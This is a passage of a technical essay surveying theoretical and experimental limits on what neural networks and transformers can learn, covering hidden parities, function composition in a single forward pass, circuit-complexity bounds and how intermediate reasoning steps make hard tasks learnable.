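Many training runs go through the same data more than once. Abbe and colleagues show that training on the same m examples at every step can also match any learner that uses m examples, if ρ < 1/(8m). About 40 examples determine a parity on 30 bits, so nine bits of precision would be enough, again in a specially built network. Their theorem that such training cannot get past the SQ limit applies only when the number of examples exceeds roughly Tp/ρ². For a run of DeepSeek's size, Tp alone is more than 10¹⁷, and dividing by ρ² raises the threshold further.

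Ordinary networks also benefit from repeated examples, by a simpler mechanism. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) studies targets that depend on a few hidden directions in a Gaussian input with d dimensions. In the simplest case, with one direction, the label is y = g(z), where z is the input's component along that direction. The *information exponent* of g is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which z^k has a nonzero covariance with the label. It is 1 for the S-shaped function tanh and 3 for g(z) = z³ − 3z. When the exponent ℓ is 3 or more, training on one fresh example per step takes on the order of d^(ℓ−1) steps to find the direction. For z³ − 3z in 5,000 dimensions, that is about 25 million steps.

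Dandi and colleagues simulated this case with batches of 15,000 examples. The network learned nothing about the direction when every step used a fresh batch, but its weights were clearly correlated with the direction after only two steps on the same batch. They proved that reusing a batch has this effect for a broad class of targets, which disproved an earlier conjecture about how much repetition could help.

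The first gradient step moves the weights partly in the direction of each training input, by an amount that depends on that input's label. When the same example is used again, the network's response to it therefore depends on its label. The second gradient then involves y multiplied by a nonlinear function of y, which acts like a transformation of the label. For y = z³ − 3z, the label has no correlation with z, because the average of yz is the average of z⁴ − 3z², or 3 − 3 = 0. But the average of y³z is 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324, so the cubed label is correlated with z and reveals the direction.

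The *generative exponent* is the smallest information exponent that can be obtained by transforming the label. It is 1 for z³ − 3z. It is 2 for z⁴ − 6z² + 3, because this function is even, so a direction and its opposite give the same value. Dandi and colleagues prove that no fixed number of steps on a reused batch of size proportional to d finds the direction of an even target like this. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) finds that about d log d examples are enough, with the number of steps growing like log d for large batches.

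*From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) reports that changing the loss function can have the same effect as repetition without reusing any examples. It also points out that the best known guarantees for continuous gradient descent on a whole training set still depend on the larger information exponent, even though this method reuses every example constantly.

Repetition gets past the limit for *correlational* queries, which can only multiply the label by a function of the input. It doesn't break the general SQ bound, because an SQ learner can query any function of an example, including y³z suitably scaled. This mechanism doesn't help with parity, because the labels are +1 and −1, so y³ equals y, and any other transformation only rescales the label and adds a constant.

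### Inputs that reveal the relevant bits

The parity bounds also depend on the inputs being uniformly random. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) analyses training on an even mixture of two input distributions, which can reveal the hidden subset. For example, suppose half the inputs are uniformly random and in the other half the three relevant bits are always equal. With bits written as +1 and −1, the label is the product of the three relevant bits, so when they are equal it matches each of them. Over the whole mixture, each relevant bit then has correlation 0.5 with the label, while every other bit has correlation zero. In the paper's analysis, the weights on irrelevant bits are at most of order 1/n after the first step.

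Biasing the individual bits has a similar effect, but larger parities need a stronger bias. When each bit is 1 25% of the time, the covariance between a relevant bit and the label falls from 0.19 for a parity of three bits to about 0.00005 for a parity of 15 bits, which takes hundreds of millions of examples to detect. If each bit is 1 only 5% of the time, the covariance for 15 bits is 0.04, and tens of thousands of examples would be more than enough.

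This suggests a curriculum, or planned order of training examples. Training could begin with strongly biased inputs, from which the network can learn which bits matter, and then move to uniform inputs. The network still has to learn the parity of those bits in the later stage, because a rough count of the ones may predict the label fairly well on biased inputs. Designing such a curriculum requires a source of suitable inputs and knowing that the target is a parity, but not knowing which bits are relevant.

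### Targets that can be learned in stages

A target may also contain its own curriculum. Consider two functions of bits that are +1 or −1:

- f = x₁x₂x₃
- g = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The function f = x₁x₂x₃, where each bit is ±1, is a 3-sparse parity, and no single bit or pair of bits predicts it. The function g = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ contains the same parity but is much easier to learn. Over all inputs, g correlates with x₁ and with no other single bit, so training first picks up x₁. Among the inputs where x₁ = 1, g equals 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which correlates with x₂. A unit in the network that already responds to x₁ therefore receives a signal about x₂. Among the inputs where x₁ and x₂ are both 1, g equals 2 + x₃, which correlates with x₃.

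Theorists call this the *staircase property*. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) generalises it by defining the *leap* of a target. The target is written as a sum of products of bits, and its leap is the largest number of new bits that any product introduces when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for g and 3 for f. For x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ it is 2, because the first product introduces two bits. For x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ it is 3, because knowing x₄ doesn't help with the other three.

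Noisy gradient descent on a target with leap L, hidden among d input bits, provably needs at least on the order of d^L steps to get below some fixed error, if the step size, gradient clipping and noise stay fixed. With 100 input bits and ignoring constants, that is at least 10,000 steps for a leap of 2 and a million for a leap of 3. The bound holds for any number of layers, provided that the training treats all input positions alike. In related Gaussian problems, Dandi and colleagues found that reusing batches lets networks learn, in two steps, some directions that the staircase theory had ruled out for training on fresh data. Leap is therefore a guide to how hard a target is only for a particular kind of training.

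### Fixed functions that ordinary networks fail to learn

A developer could build a single known function into a network, but ordinary random starting weights do not contain it. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove hardness for fixed functions by extending the symmetry argument that Abbe and Sandon used for parities. If the starting weights have the same distribution for every input position, a network that learns a function must also learn every version of it with the inputs reordered. If the distribution is also symmetric around zero, the network must learn every version with some of the input signs flipped. The lower bounds for learning a family of functions therefore apply to the single function.

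They show that noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks of this kind can predict a function of d bits noticeably better than a constant output of zero exactly when the function meets a condition on its parities. Any function on bits is a weighted sum of parities, and at least one parity with a non-negligible weight must involve either a bounded number of bits or all but a bounded number. Two layers are enough for every function that meets this condition, so extra depth doesn't make more functions learnable in this weak sense.

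They also have a result for stochastic gradient descent without added gradient noise. The target function sums the inputs, each +1 or −1, and takes the remainder after division by 8. The labels contain random errors. If a fully connected network with symmetric starting weights could learn this function accurately, it could also learn the function with an unknown set of input signs flipped, which would solve the problem of learning parities from noisy labels. If that problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, training cannot succeed in polynomial time. They caution that real data rarely have such perfect symmetry, so the results may not apply to them.

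The symmetry argument fails for the parity of all the bits, because reordering the inputs leaves the function unchanged and flipping their signs changes at most its overall sign. Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that a network can make some progress on learning this parity from random starting weights of −1, 0 and 1. Training had failed in experiments with the more usual Gaussian weights, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà left the reason as an open question.

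Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved a hardness result for networks with one hidden layer of standard units and Gaussian starting weights, trained by gradient descent with Gaussian noise. For any fixed parity on a sufficiently large subset S of the bits, including the parity of all the bits, training needs a number of steps exponential in the size of S to make more than exponentially small progress.

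The main step bounds the correlation between a parity over the bits in S and a threshold unit, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the bits is positive. When the weights are Gaussian, the average square of this correlation is below 6e^(−|S|/4). The gradient is therefore tiny for nearly all settings of the weights, and the noise outweighs it. Training then behaves like a random walk, which is very unlikely to reach one of the rare regions where the gradient is large. One such region is where the weights are all nearly equal, so a unit whose weights all start at 1 can find parities that a unit with Gaussian starting weights misses.

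This only roughly explains the failure. For a network with 2,000 inputs, 2,000 hidden units, 1,000 steps, and starting weights and noise of standard deviation 1, the theorem applies only to parities of at least about 1,700 bits, but in experiments training already fails at around 30. The proof also uses a loss that rewards correlation with the label, and it covers the squared loss only for a single unit. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard to learn for a very broad class of networks, including under stochastic gradient descent.

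### Letting a pretrained model propose the program

The limits on learning a parity by gradient descent do not apply to a trained model that writes a program to find it. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the data. If a program of L symbols from an alphabet of size A computes the target, about L log A examples are enough to identify a good program. Searching for one is difficult because there are A^L candidates. For ten-character programs in the 128-symbol ASCII alphabet, that is about 10²¹.

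The method uses a language model to narrow the search. The model receives 100 labelled examples and proposes up to five Python programs. A separate procedure runs each program on another 100 examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The model's weights never change. If each proposal independently has a one-half chance of being right, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 32, however many possible programs there are.

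They tested inputs of 100 bits with four kinds of parity: all the bits, the first half, three random bits and ten random bits. OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking, which could run code, found programs that were 100% accurate on 10,000 new examples for all four. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten bits out of 100. They also trained a transformer with 75 million weights from scratch on 100,000 examples of the ten-bit parity. It fitted its training data perfectly but scored 50.7% on new data.

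Singhal and colleagues offer a lower bound to explain the transformer's failure. Training that updates one weight at a time, with gradients of c bits per example, needs at least on the order of √N/2^c examples, where N is the number of candidate parities. Ignoring constants, this is about 16,000 examples for the ten-bit parity with 8-bit gradients and about 63 with 16-bit gradients. Both figures are below the 100,000 examples at which the transformer failed, so the bound doesn't predict that failure, and the experiment is better evidence than the theorem.

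Most of the difference came from giving the model tools. Without them, GPT-5-Thinking found the parity of all the bits, which requires no search for a subset, but the programs it proposed for the other three scored between 50% and 51%. An agent that can run code can use Gaussian elimination on the examples. Requiring the model to write a program also mattered. When it had the same tools but was asked to label new inputs directly, it scored 79% on the ten-bit parity.

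The method depends on the model being likely to propose the right kind of program. It learned to recognise prime numbers perfectly, but accuracy fell to 80.6% when the task was to recognise whether the input plus 47 was prime. The program for the second task is barely longer, but less familiar. On labels computed from SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose output is designed to look random, every method stayed near chance.

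Gradient descent also produced the language model that proposes the programs. Training on text and code taught the model general methods for solving problems, and it could then use one to find a parity that gradient descent would not have found from the examples. A proof that training cannot find a function from labelled examples therefore doesn't show that a model trained on other data can't work it out.

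## Why composing functions is hard in a single forward pass

Composing two functions means applying one to the result of the other. If g gives each person's mother and f gives each person's profession, then f(g(John)) is the profession of John's mother. A reader who has seen "the mother of John is Helen" and "Helen is a doctor" needs two lookups to find this profession, and the second depends on the result of the first. Family trees allow longer chains, such as the mother of the father of the mother of John.

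A language model predicts its next token in one *forward pass*, a run of the network from the input text to a prediction. In a transformer, the pass goes through a fixed number of layers, however long the chain is. Each layer contains an operation called attention, which gathers information for each position in the text from other positions. It compares the contents of that position with the tokens elsewhere and averages the information stored at those tokens, giving more weight to better matches. At the position where the network has to answer the question about John, it can collect "Helen" in one layer and Helen's profession in the next. The lookups must happen in that order because the network needs Helen's name to search for her profession.

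A network therefore seems unable to compute a chain with many more steps than it has layers, unless the chain has a shortcut. Parity, for example, is a composition in which each 1 flips a switch and each 0 leaves it alone. Because the order of the flips doesn't matter, the network could count all the ones at once and check whether the total is odd. For most functions the order does matter, so counting isn't enough.

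### How much one position can collect

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single attention layer cannot reliably compose two functions if the functions are large enough. The proof uses communication complexity, which studies how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each holds part of the input.

Suppose Grace knows everyone's mother, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier has to find the profession of John's mother. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other. Grace tells him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know this, so her message has to work whoever John's mother is.

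With n people and n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists of who does what, and it takes n log₂ n bits to specify one. If Faye sends fewer bits than that, at least two lists must produce the same message. Those lists disagree about at least one person, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier can't tell which profession is right.

The position that must answer the question is in the same situation as Xavier. An attention layer has several *heads*, which each collect information separately. The output of one head at this position is

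(r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + …) / (r₁ + r₂ + …),

where vⱼ is a list of d numbers computed from token j, and rⱼ is the weight on that token. The tokens that describe the professions contribute one partial sum above the line and one below it, which makes d + 1 numbers. With H heads and p bits per number, everything the position receives about professions fits into H(d + 1)p bits. The layer must therefore get some questions wrong whenever

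H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

For a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits, and the right side exceeds it at about 14,350 people. For a small layer with 8 heads and 64 numbers per head, the limit is about 855 people.

Peng and colleagues also show that when the functions are random, the error rate is at least R/(3n log₂ n), where R is the number of missing bits. For the larger layer and 30,000 people, that is 18.5%. The bound approaches one third as n grows but never reaches it, so the theorem allows for a layer that is right most of the time. The bound also depends on the functions being random, because lists with some regularity need fewer than n log₂ n bits. If everyone in the list were a doctor, for example, Faye could convey that in a word.

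The proof barely uses the facts about mothers. Peng and colleagues point out that it also covers a prompt that lists many birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to come from the last position. That position doesn't hold Einstein's name when the layer starts. A second layer removes this obstacle, because the name can reach the last position in the first layer and the birthplace can reach it in the second. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not hold for more than one layer, and current models have dozens.

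*Limits of Deep Learning* extends the one-layer result to state-space models, an alternative to transformers that passes a state of limited size from one token to the next. A single state-space layer cannot compose functions over large domains without an impractically large state.

### One layer too few

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit on Transformers with any fixed number of layers L. In their task, the prompt describes L functions and ends with a query. Each step applies the next function to the previous result and one part of the query. For example, if the query is "John: mother, father, father", each step takes the person reached so far and looks up the next relation.

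The order of the prompt is essential. Today's prominent language models are *decoders*, in which each position can only receive information from earlier tokens. The functions come before the query, so the model cannot use the query to compute parts of the chain while it processes the functions. The function needed last also comes first in the prompt.

The theorem covers decoders with L layers. If n is the length of the prompt, they cannot solve the task whenever

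Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

With one more layer (L + 1 in total), a decoder can solve the task with a number of weights that grows only like a power of log n. An *encoder*, in which every position can also use later tokens, needs only on the order of log L layers, because it can join neighbouring steps into pairs, pairs into groups of four, and so on.

The proof again has people exchanging messages, with one round per layer. Each person holds one function or the query, and people later in the prompt can question people earlier in it. Round by round, Chen and colleagues build a large set of possible functions for the earlier people that would all produce the same messages to the later ones, each time keeping the messages that rule out the fewest possibilities. After L rounds, the person with the query has received identical messages for at least two versions of the last function that require different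 answers to some query, so the answer to that query must be wrong for one of them.

Unlike most limits on deep transformers, this one needs no unproven assumption. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) calls it the only unconditional lower bound to date, but notes that the proof doesn't apply to transformers with any encoder units.

But at realistic model sizes, the theorem applies only to prompts too long to exist. For two layers the exponent is 2⁻⁸, or 1/256. With 96 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, Hdp is 196,608, so the theorem starts to apply when the prompt has about 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens. More layers make this figure even larger. Real decoders may fail on much shorter prompts, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do. It does prove that removing a single layer can turn a task that a small network solves into one that requires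 a very wide network.

Quanta Magazine's summary of the result, that some compositional problems will always be beyond transformer-based language models, is right only if the problems can grow without limit while the model stays the same and answers in one pass.

### Transformers as shallow circuits

A different approach compares a transformer with a circuit of logic gates. The *depth* of a circuit is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the input length n. These circuits can use NOT gates, as well as AND, OR and majority gates with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1.

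In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that one forward pass of a transformer belongs to TC⁰. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states the result for a fixed number of layers and for numbers whose precision grows no faster than log n. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that polynomial growth in width or precision doesn't take the network beyond TC⁰. This is because a constant number of layers performs a constant number of attention operations, and each one computes weighted averages, which shallow circuits can do. Extra width and precision only give the network more room to store intermediate values.

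Peng and colleagues use a simpler version of this argument, based on memory. A computer could calculate any value in the top layer by using a few counters to step through the tokens, recomputing values from the layer below whenever it needed them instead of storing them. This is very slow, but each layer needs only a fixed number of counters, so the memory required grows like log n, where n is the number of tokens. A fixed-depth transformer therefore cannot solve a task that requires more memory than this once the input is long enough.

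Several tasks probably require more than a single forward pass can compute. One is reachability, which asks whether a chain of permitted steps leads from one point to another, such as whether one person descends from another in a large family record. Another is evaluating an arbitrary circuit of gates. Peng and colleagues also list deciding whether a set of equations has a solution when each equation specifies whether a sum is odd or even. Gaussian elimination solves such equations and is also the method that recovers a hidden parity from examples, so a single pass probably cannot carry it out.

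These conclusions are only probable because each depends on a conjecture. For reachability, the conjecture is that L ≠ NL, meaning that a computer with logarithmic memory can solve more problems if it can guess correctly at each step. Most complexity theorists believe this, but no one has proved it.

The same is true of TC⁰. It is strictly larger than AC⁰, which lacks majority gates, because AC⁰ circuits provably cannot compute the majority of their inputs. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* places constant-precision transformers inside AC⁰, so they cannot compute majority either, and this limit is unconditional. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that the next two inclusions above TC⁰ are not known to be strict. The class directly above TC⁰ is NC¹, whose circuits have two-input gates and depth proportional to log n. By a theorem of David Barrington, composing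 a long list of rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, constant-depth circuits with majority gates could do this too.

*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reports that no explicit lower bound is known for TC⁰ circuits beyond a small constant depth. Chen and colleagues explain that the partial results don't help because the best ones show that certain tasks need slightly more than n wires, while simulating even one attention layer takes about n² wires. Their own proof avoids this problem by using the fact that a decoder's positions cannot see later tokens.

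Conjectures of this sort can fail. For decades, theorists derived hardness results from the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Peng and colleagues do not rely on that hypothesis. They rely on L ≠ NL, which has not been refuted but has not become easier to prove either. A month later, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about circuits that add and multiply, but Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

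### Compositions that are hard to learn

A transformer may be able to represent a composition that training never finds. Chen and colleagues note that two layers are enough to represent parity, but the small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on it did little better than guessing. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes this kind of failure to the shape of the loss landscape (the loss as a function of the weights).

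The *sensitivity* of a function at a given input is the number of positions where changing one bit changes the answer. The parity of 101 bits always has sensitivity 101, while the majority of 101 bits has an average sensitivity of about 8, because one bit matters only when the other 100 are tied. Attention takes averages, and changing one token out of n usually shifts an average by something like 1/n. To compute parity, later parts of the network have to turn that tiny shift into the opposite answer. A network that amplifies tiny shifts in its inputs also reacts strongly to tiny changes in its weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that transformers whose output depends sensitively on many positions sit at isolated points in parameter space, where small changes to the weights sharply increase the loss. Gradient descent has trouble reaching such points and tends to find less sensitive functions instead.

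*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) turns this idea into a bound on a transformer's error on new inputs. The bound depends on how the function breaks down into a weighted sum of parities, where ω is the number of parities and D is the largest number of bits in any of them. Lintilhac and Shaikh design a transformer by hand for each such function and show that the steepness of the loss around it is at most of order ωD³. This limit on steepness is a thousand times higher for a parity of 20 bits than for a parity of two bits. They then show that if training fits the data with weights at least as small and a loss at least as flat as in their design, the error on new inputs is limited.

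This result guarantees that learning succeeds for simple functions, but its weak guarantee for complicated ones doesn't prove that learning fails. The fully worked-out bound is also very loose. For a sum of ten two-bit parities on 20 bits, it is informative only with about two billion examples, though only 1,048,576 different inputs exist. Using a measured value for one term reduces the requirement to 8,192 examples. The trained networks had a flatter loss and smaller weights than the design, by a factor of roughly 100.

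The statistical query (SQ) argument from parities applies almost unchanged to longer chains. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses *k-fold composition*. The input contains k rearrangements of N items and a starting item. Another k rearrangements are hidden and the same for every example. The answer is the item reached by applying the visible and hidden rearrangements in turn.

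With five items and k = 10, there are 120¹⁰, or about 6 × 10²⁰, possible sets of hidden rearrangements. A few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the right set, but partial knowledge barely helps find it. If the learner's guess for one hidden rearrangement is badly wrong, the visible ones scramble the error and the final answer is close to random. Wang and colleagues construct a large set of such functions with very small pairwise correlations. An SQ learner therefore needs either exponential computing time or exponentially many examples in k.

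Wang and colleagues' remedy is to include shorter chains in the training data. A one-step example directly reveals part of a hidden rearrangement. Once a network has learned single steps, it can learn pairs of steps, and then pairs of pairs. They prove that gradient descent then succeeds in time polynomial in k, on a transformer with on the order of log k layers, whether the short examples come first or are mixed in with the long ones. The lower bound therefore applies to training sets that contain only the hardest examples, unlike ordinary text.

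### Multiplication, puzzles and pointer chains

The best-known experiments on composition date from early 2023. Nouha Dziri and colleagues gave GPT-4 multiplication problems and versions of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle in which clues about a row of houses determine who lives where and who owns the zebra. Quanta Magazine reports these success rates:

| Task | GPT-4's success rate |
|---|---|
| Three-digit times three-digit numbers | 59% |
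| Four-digit times four-digit numbers | 4% |
| Puzzle with two houses, two attributes each | 100% |
| Puzzle with four houses, four attributes each | 10% |
| Puzzle with five houses, five attributes each | 0% |

Dziri's team then fine-tuned the older GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication examples. The model did very well on new problems like those in training. The training data included three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit multiplication, but the model got only 2% of four-digit by three-digit problems right. Dziri concluded that it had not learned the underlying method.

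Peng and colleagues believe that their conditional theorem explains much of these results, but this is doubtful for multiplication. Evaluating an arbitrary arithmetic circuit is hard in their sense, but multiplication is a particular circuit with a shortcut. Long multiplication adds up shifted copies of one of the numbers, and TC⁰ circuits can add many numbers at once, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a fixed-depth transformer to fail at it. An asymptotic theorem also cannot establish anything about four-digit numbers in particular.

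How the model receives the numbers may matter more than how many layers it has. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained transformers to add 20-digit numbers, then tested them on 100-digit numbers. Accuracy was about 3% with the usual input format and 98% when they added information about each digit's position, so the number of layers was evidently not what limited the model.

In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) asked how much data it takes to learn a composition when the training set also teaches its parts. They trained LLaMA models from scratch on four tasks. In one, the model has to jump between words in a string by matching the last two characters of the current word to the first two of the next, so a word ending in "ab" leads to "ab4fq". But the model outputs only the word to the right of each match. To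 produce its next word, it must do three dependent lookups in a single forward pass: find the left neighbour of the word it has just written, then the match for that neighbour, then the word to the right of the match.

The training data also included four sub-tasks: copying, reverse copying, following the jumps, and writing out the jumps together with the neighbours. A model with 150 million weights learned all four. Thomm and colleagues had hoped that the full jumping task would need fewer examples than the hardest sub-task, or at least fewer than all the sub-tasks combined. It took a million examples, roughly ten times the combined number, and leaving out the sub-tasks made little difference. The other three tasks, which included multiplication, also needed more data than their parts combined. A simple search procedure with 121 adjustable settings learned the jumping task from a single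 example when it was given the sub-tasks as ready-made operations.

One variation supports the idea that the larger model had trouble learning the task because it lacked a training signal for the middle of the chain. Thomm and colleagues trained the middle layers of a smaller model, with 28 million weights, to predict intermediate results. It learned the task from 300,000 examples, while the larger model scored 0% with that many.

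They also prove that, for some sequences of datasets, models that memorise their examples need vastly more data than an ideal learner. In the proof, the training set contains a hard combinatorial problem and the test set requires its solution. The theorem doesn't show that jumping between words or multiplying numbers resembles these datasets, so the result with a million examples is better evidence.

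### What became of the forecasts

Many people took these results as predictions about language models in general. Quanta Magazine suggested in early 2025 that there might be fundamental computational limits on what they can do, and that writing out intermediate steps only extends their pattern matching. *Limits of Deep Learning* called for "innovative solutions" to overcome fundamental barriers in current architectures.

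Forecasts about the models as a whole have not held up. In 2022 Fortnow listed multiplying large numbers among the things machine learning seemed unable to learn, and he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his own proofs. By November 2026, he wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), AI models were finding the proofs themselves. His examples include a computer-generated and formally checked proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A formal proof is a very long composition, because each line depends on earlier lines and a computer rejects the whole proof if one step is wrong. These proofs are also hard to reconcile with Dziri's suggestion that models might be unable to reason beyond their training data on hard tasks, since the problems had no known solution to imitate.

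The narrower forecast, about answers given in a single pass, has held up better, as suggested by the difference Altabaa and colleagues found between models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each written token starts a new forward pass that can build on the last one, so the depth limit applies to each step and not to the whole answer (see the next section). Tools avoid the limit altogether. For example, a model that can run code can write a line that multiplies two numbers instead of multiplying them itself. But in 2024 Thomm and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini could not reliably correct their own code on the jumping tasks, even over several rounds.

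Peng and colleagues called complexity results of this kind "mere warnings" and listed the caveats: a single layer, large domains, unproven conjectures and instances above some unknown size. None of those theorems has turned out to be false, but many readers mistakenly applied a limit on one forward pass to systems that use thousands of them.

### When the facts are in the weights

Some compositions that look hard turn out to be easy, even in a single pass. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case with a *path-star graph*, in which several separate paths start at one central node. The model receives the far end of a path and must write out the path from the centre. The first step is difficult because there is one candidate for each path, and the obvious way to choose is to follow the links back from the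 far end, one at a time, before writing anything.

Earlier researchers designed this graph to defeat models trained to predict the next token, and training does fail when each prompt contains a new graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead used one fixed graph, which the model had to memorise. The training data contained every link and the complete paths to some of the far ends. The model then found paths it had not seen in training, including the difficult first step.

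If the model had stored the links between nodes as a table, choosing the first node would have required a chain of lookups, and the model would have had to learn the whole chain from a training signal that rewards only the final result. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the model's internal representation instead placed nodes on the same path close together. The model could then choose the first node in one step, by finding the candidate nearest to the given end. Training produces this arrangement even when a table would be no larger, and the researchers do not know why.

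This is consistent with the communication bound, which applies to functions that the model first sees in the prompt and must combine in one pass. Here the model could learn during training which nodes belong together. A model may therefore immediately answer a question about a well-known family's great-grandparents, yet fail on an equally long chain of family relationships between strangers described in the prompt.

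## How intermediate steps make hard tasks learnable

Hidden parities and long compositions are hard to learn from final answers alone because a learner gains almost nothing from getting only some of the parts right. If the training examples also include the intermediate results, the learner can find each part separately. The intermediate results a language model writes before its answer are called a *chain of thought*, or a scratchpad in some papers.

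### A running parity

Suppose the hidden subset is bits 3, 11, 20 and 42 of a 50-bit input. A *running parity* lists the parity of the first hidden bit, then of the first two, the first three, and all four. If the four bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the running parity is 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last digit is the answer.

The first digit copies a bit, and every later digit depends only on the previous digit and one new bit. The third digit always equals bit 20 when the second digit is 0, and is always its opposite when the second digit is 1. Every other input bit matches the third digit only half the time. A unit that responds to the second digit therefore gets a strong signal about bit 20, and averaging over about a hundred examples is enough to identify it. Ordinary gradient training on final answers alone needs on the order of 125,000 examples for a problem of this size.

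There are 230,300 ways to choose four bits out of 50. With a running parity, the learner chooses the four bits one at a time, from at most 50 each time, so it has at most 200 candidates to check. If it doesn't know that each digit builds on the previous one, it has to try every pair of earlier symbols, but that is still only 4,029 candidates.

| Hidden subset | Candidates, final answer only | Candidates, running parity |
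|---|---|---|
| 4 of 50 bits | 230,300 | 200 |
| 6 of 50 bits | 15,890,700 | 300 |
| 15 of 30 bits | 155,117,520 | 450 |

The steps help mainly by making the right subset of bits easy to find. The extra information they provide matters less, since about 18 final answers could already identify the four bits out of 50.

Intermediate steps have to be small to make a hard task learnable. Suppose the task is to find the parity of 16 hidden bits out of 50, and the examples give only the parity of the first eight hidden bits and the parity of all 16. For the first step alone, there are then 536,878,650 possible sets of eight bits.

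### Proofs for supervised steps

Early theory showed only that training fails without intermediate steps. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gave the first proof that a neural network succeeds with them. The paper analysed a simple recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time, learning the parity of an unknown half of d input bits. The steps form a tree, with parities of pairs of bits from that half, then of pairs of pairs, and so on. With 64 input bits, the half contains 32 bits and the tree has 31 steps. The number of examples and gradient updates needed grows polynomially with d but exponentially with the number of earlier symbols each step depends on.

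During training, the network receives the correct earlier steps regardless of its own predictions, which is called *teacher forcing*. When the trained network runs alone, it builds on its own steps, but its final answer can be wrong only if at least one step is wrong. The final answer's error rate is therefore at most the sum of the steps' error rates. With 31 steps and an error rate of 0.1% for each, it is at most 3.1%.

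Wies and colleagues extended the result to every function computable in polynomial time, because any such computation breaks down into small operations on a few earlier results. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from final answers alone. But someone who already knows how to compute the function has to write the steps, so the theorem is about teaching a network a known method, which is easier than discovering one.

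Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, used the same tree of steps with a one-layer transformer. With teacher forcing and somewhat more than d² examples, a single gradient update is enough to learn parity. Attention starts evenly spread over all earlier positions. For each step, the gradient is noticeably larger at the two correct positions than at the others, so one very large update moves almost all the attention to them. Training only has to find these positions, because the network has a fixed function that turns the average of two bits into their parity.

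Without teacher forcing, errors in early steps spoil the later ones. To prevent this, Kim and Suzuki added a self-check that runs random unlabelled strings through the network. While any result at one level of the tree is stuck near a constant value, the network blanks out the levels above it. The network then learns one level per update, so 32 hidden bits take five updates. Training still requires supervised steps, because the loss compares every generated step with the correct one.

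They also tested this on 100,000 examples with 32 hidden bits out of 64. The model made no progress when trained on final answers alone. Supervising the intermediate steps without teacher forcing or the self-check improved those steps but never the final answer. Adding either one solved the task.

Kim and Suzuki's lower bound for learning without steps is weaker than this contrast suggests. With d¹⁵ examples, for instance, it shows only that learning takes at least about d gradient queries. It also assumes the errors in the gradients are as unhelpful as possible. The bound becomes exponential only when the number of examples is exponential too.

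Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, proved a larger gap by limiting memory. They studied parities of k out of n bits, where k is smaller than n by only a few logarithmic factors. A small transformer learns such a parity from roughly n examples if they include the running parity, but needs a number exponential in k if they don't. The lower bound applies when training goes through the data a fixed number of times and stores fewer than about nk bits. Unlike the statistical query (SQ) bound, it does not depend on noisy gradients, so it also covers training on one example at a time. Gaussian elimination avoids the bound by storing about n examples of n bits each.

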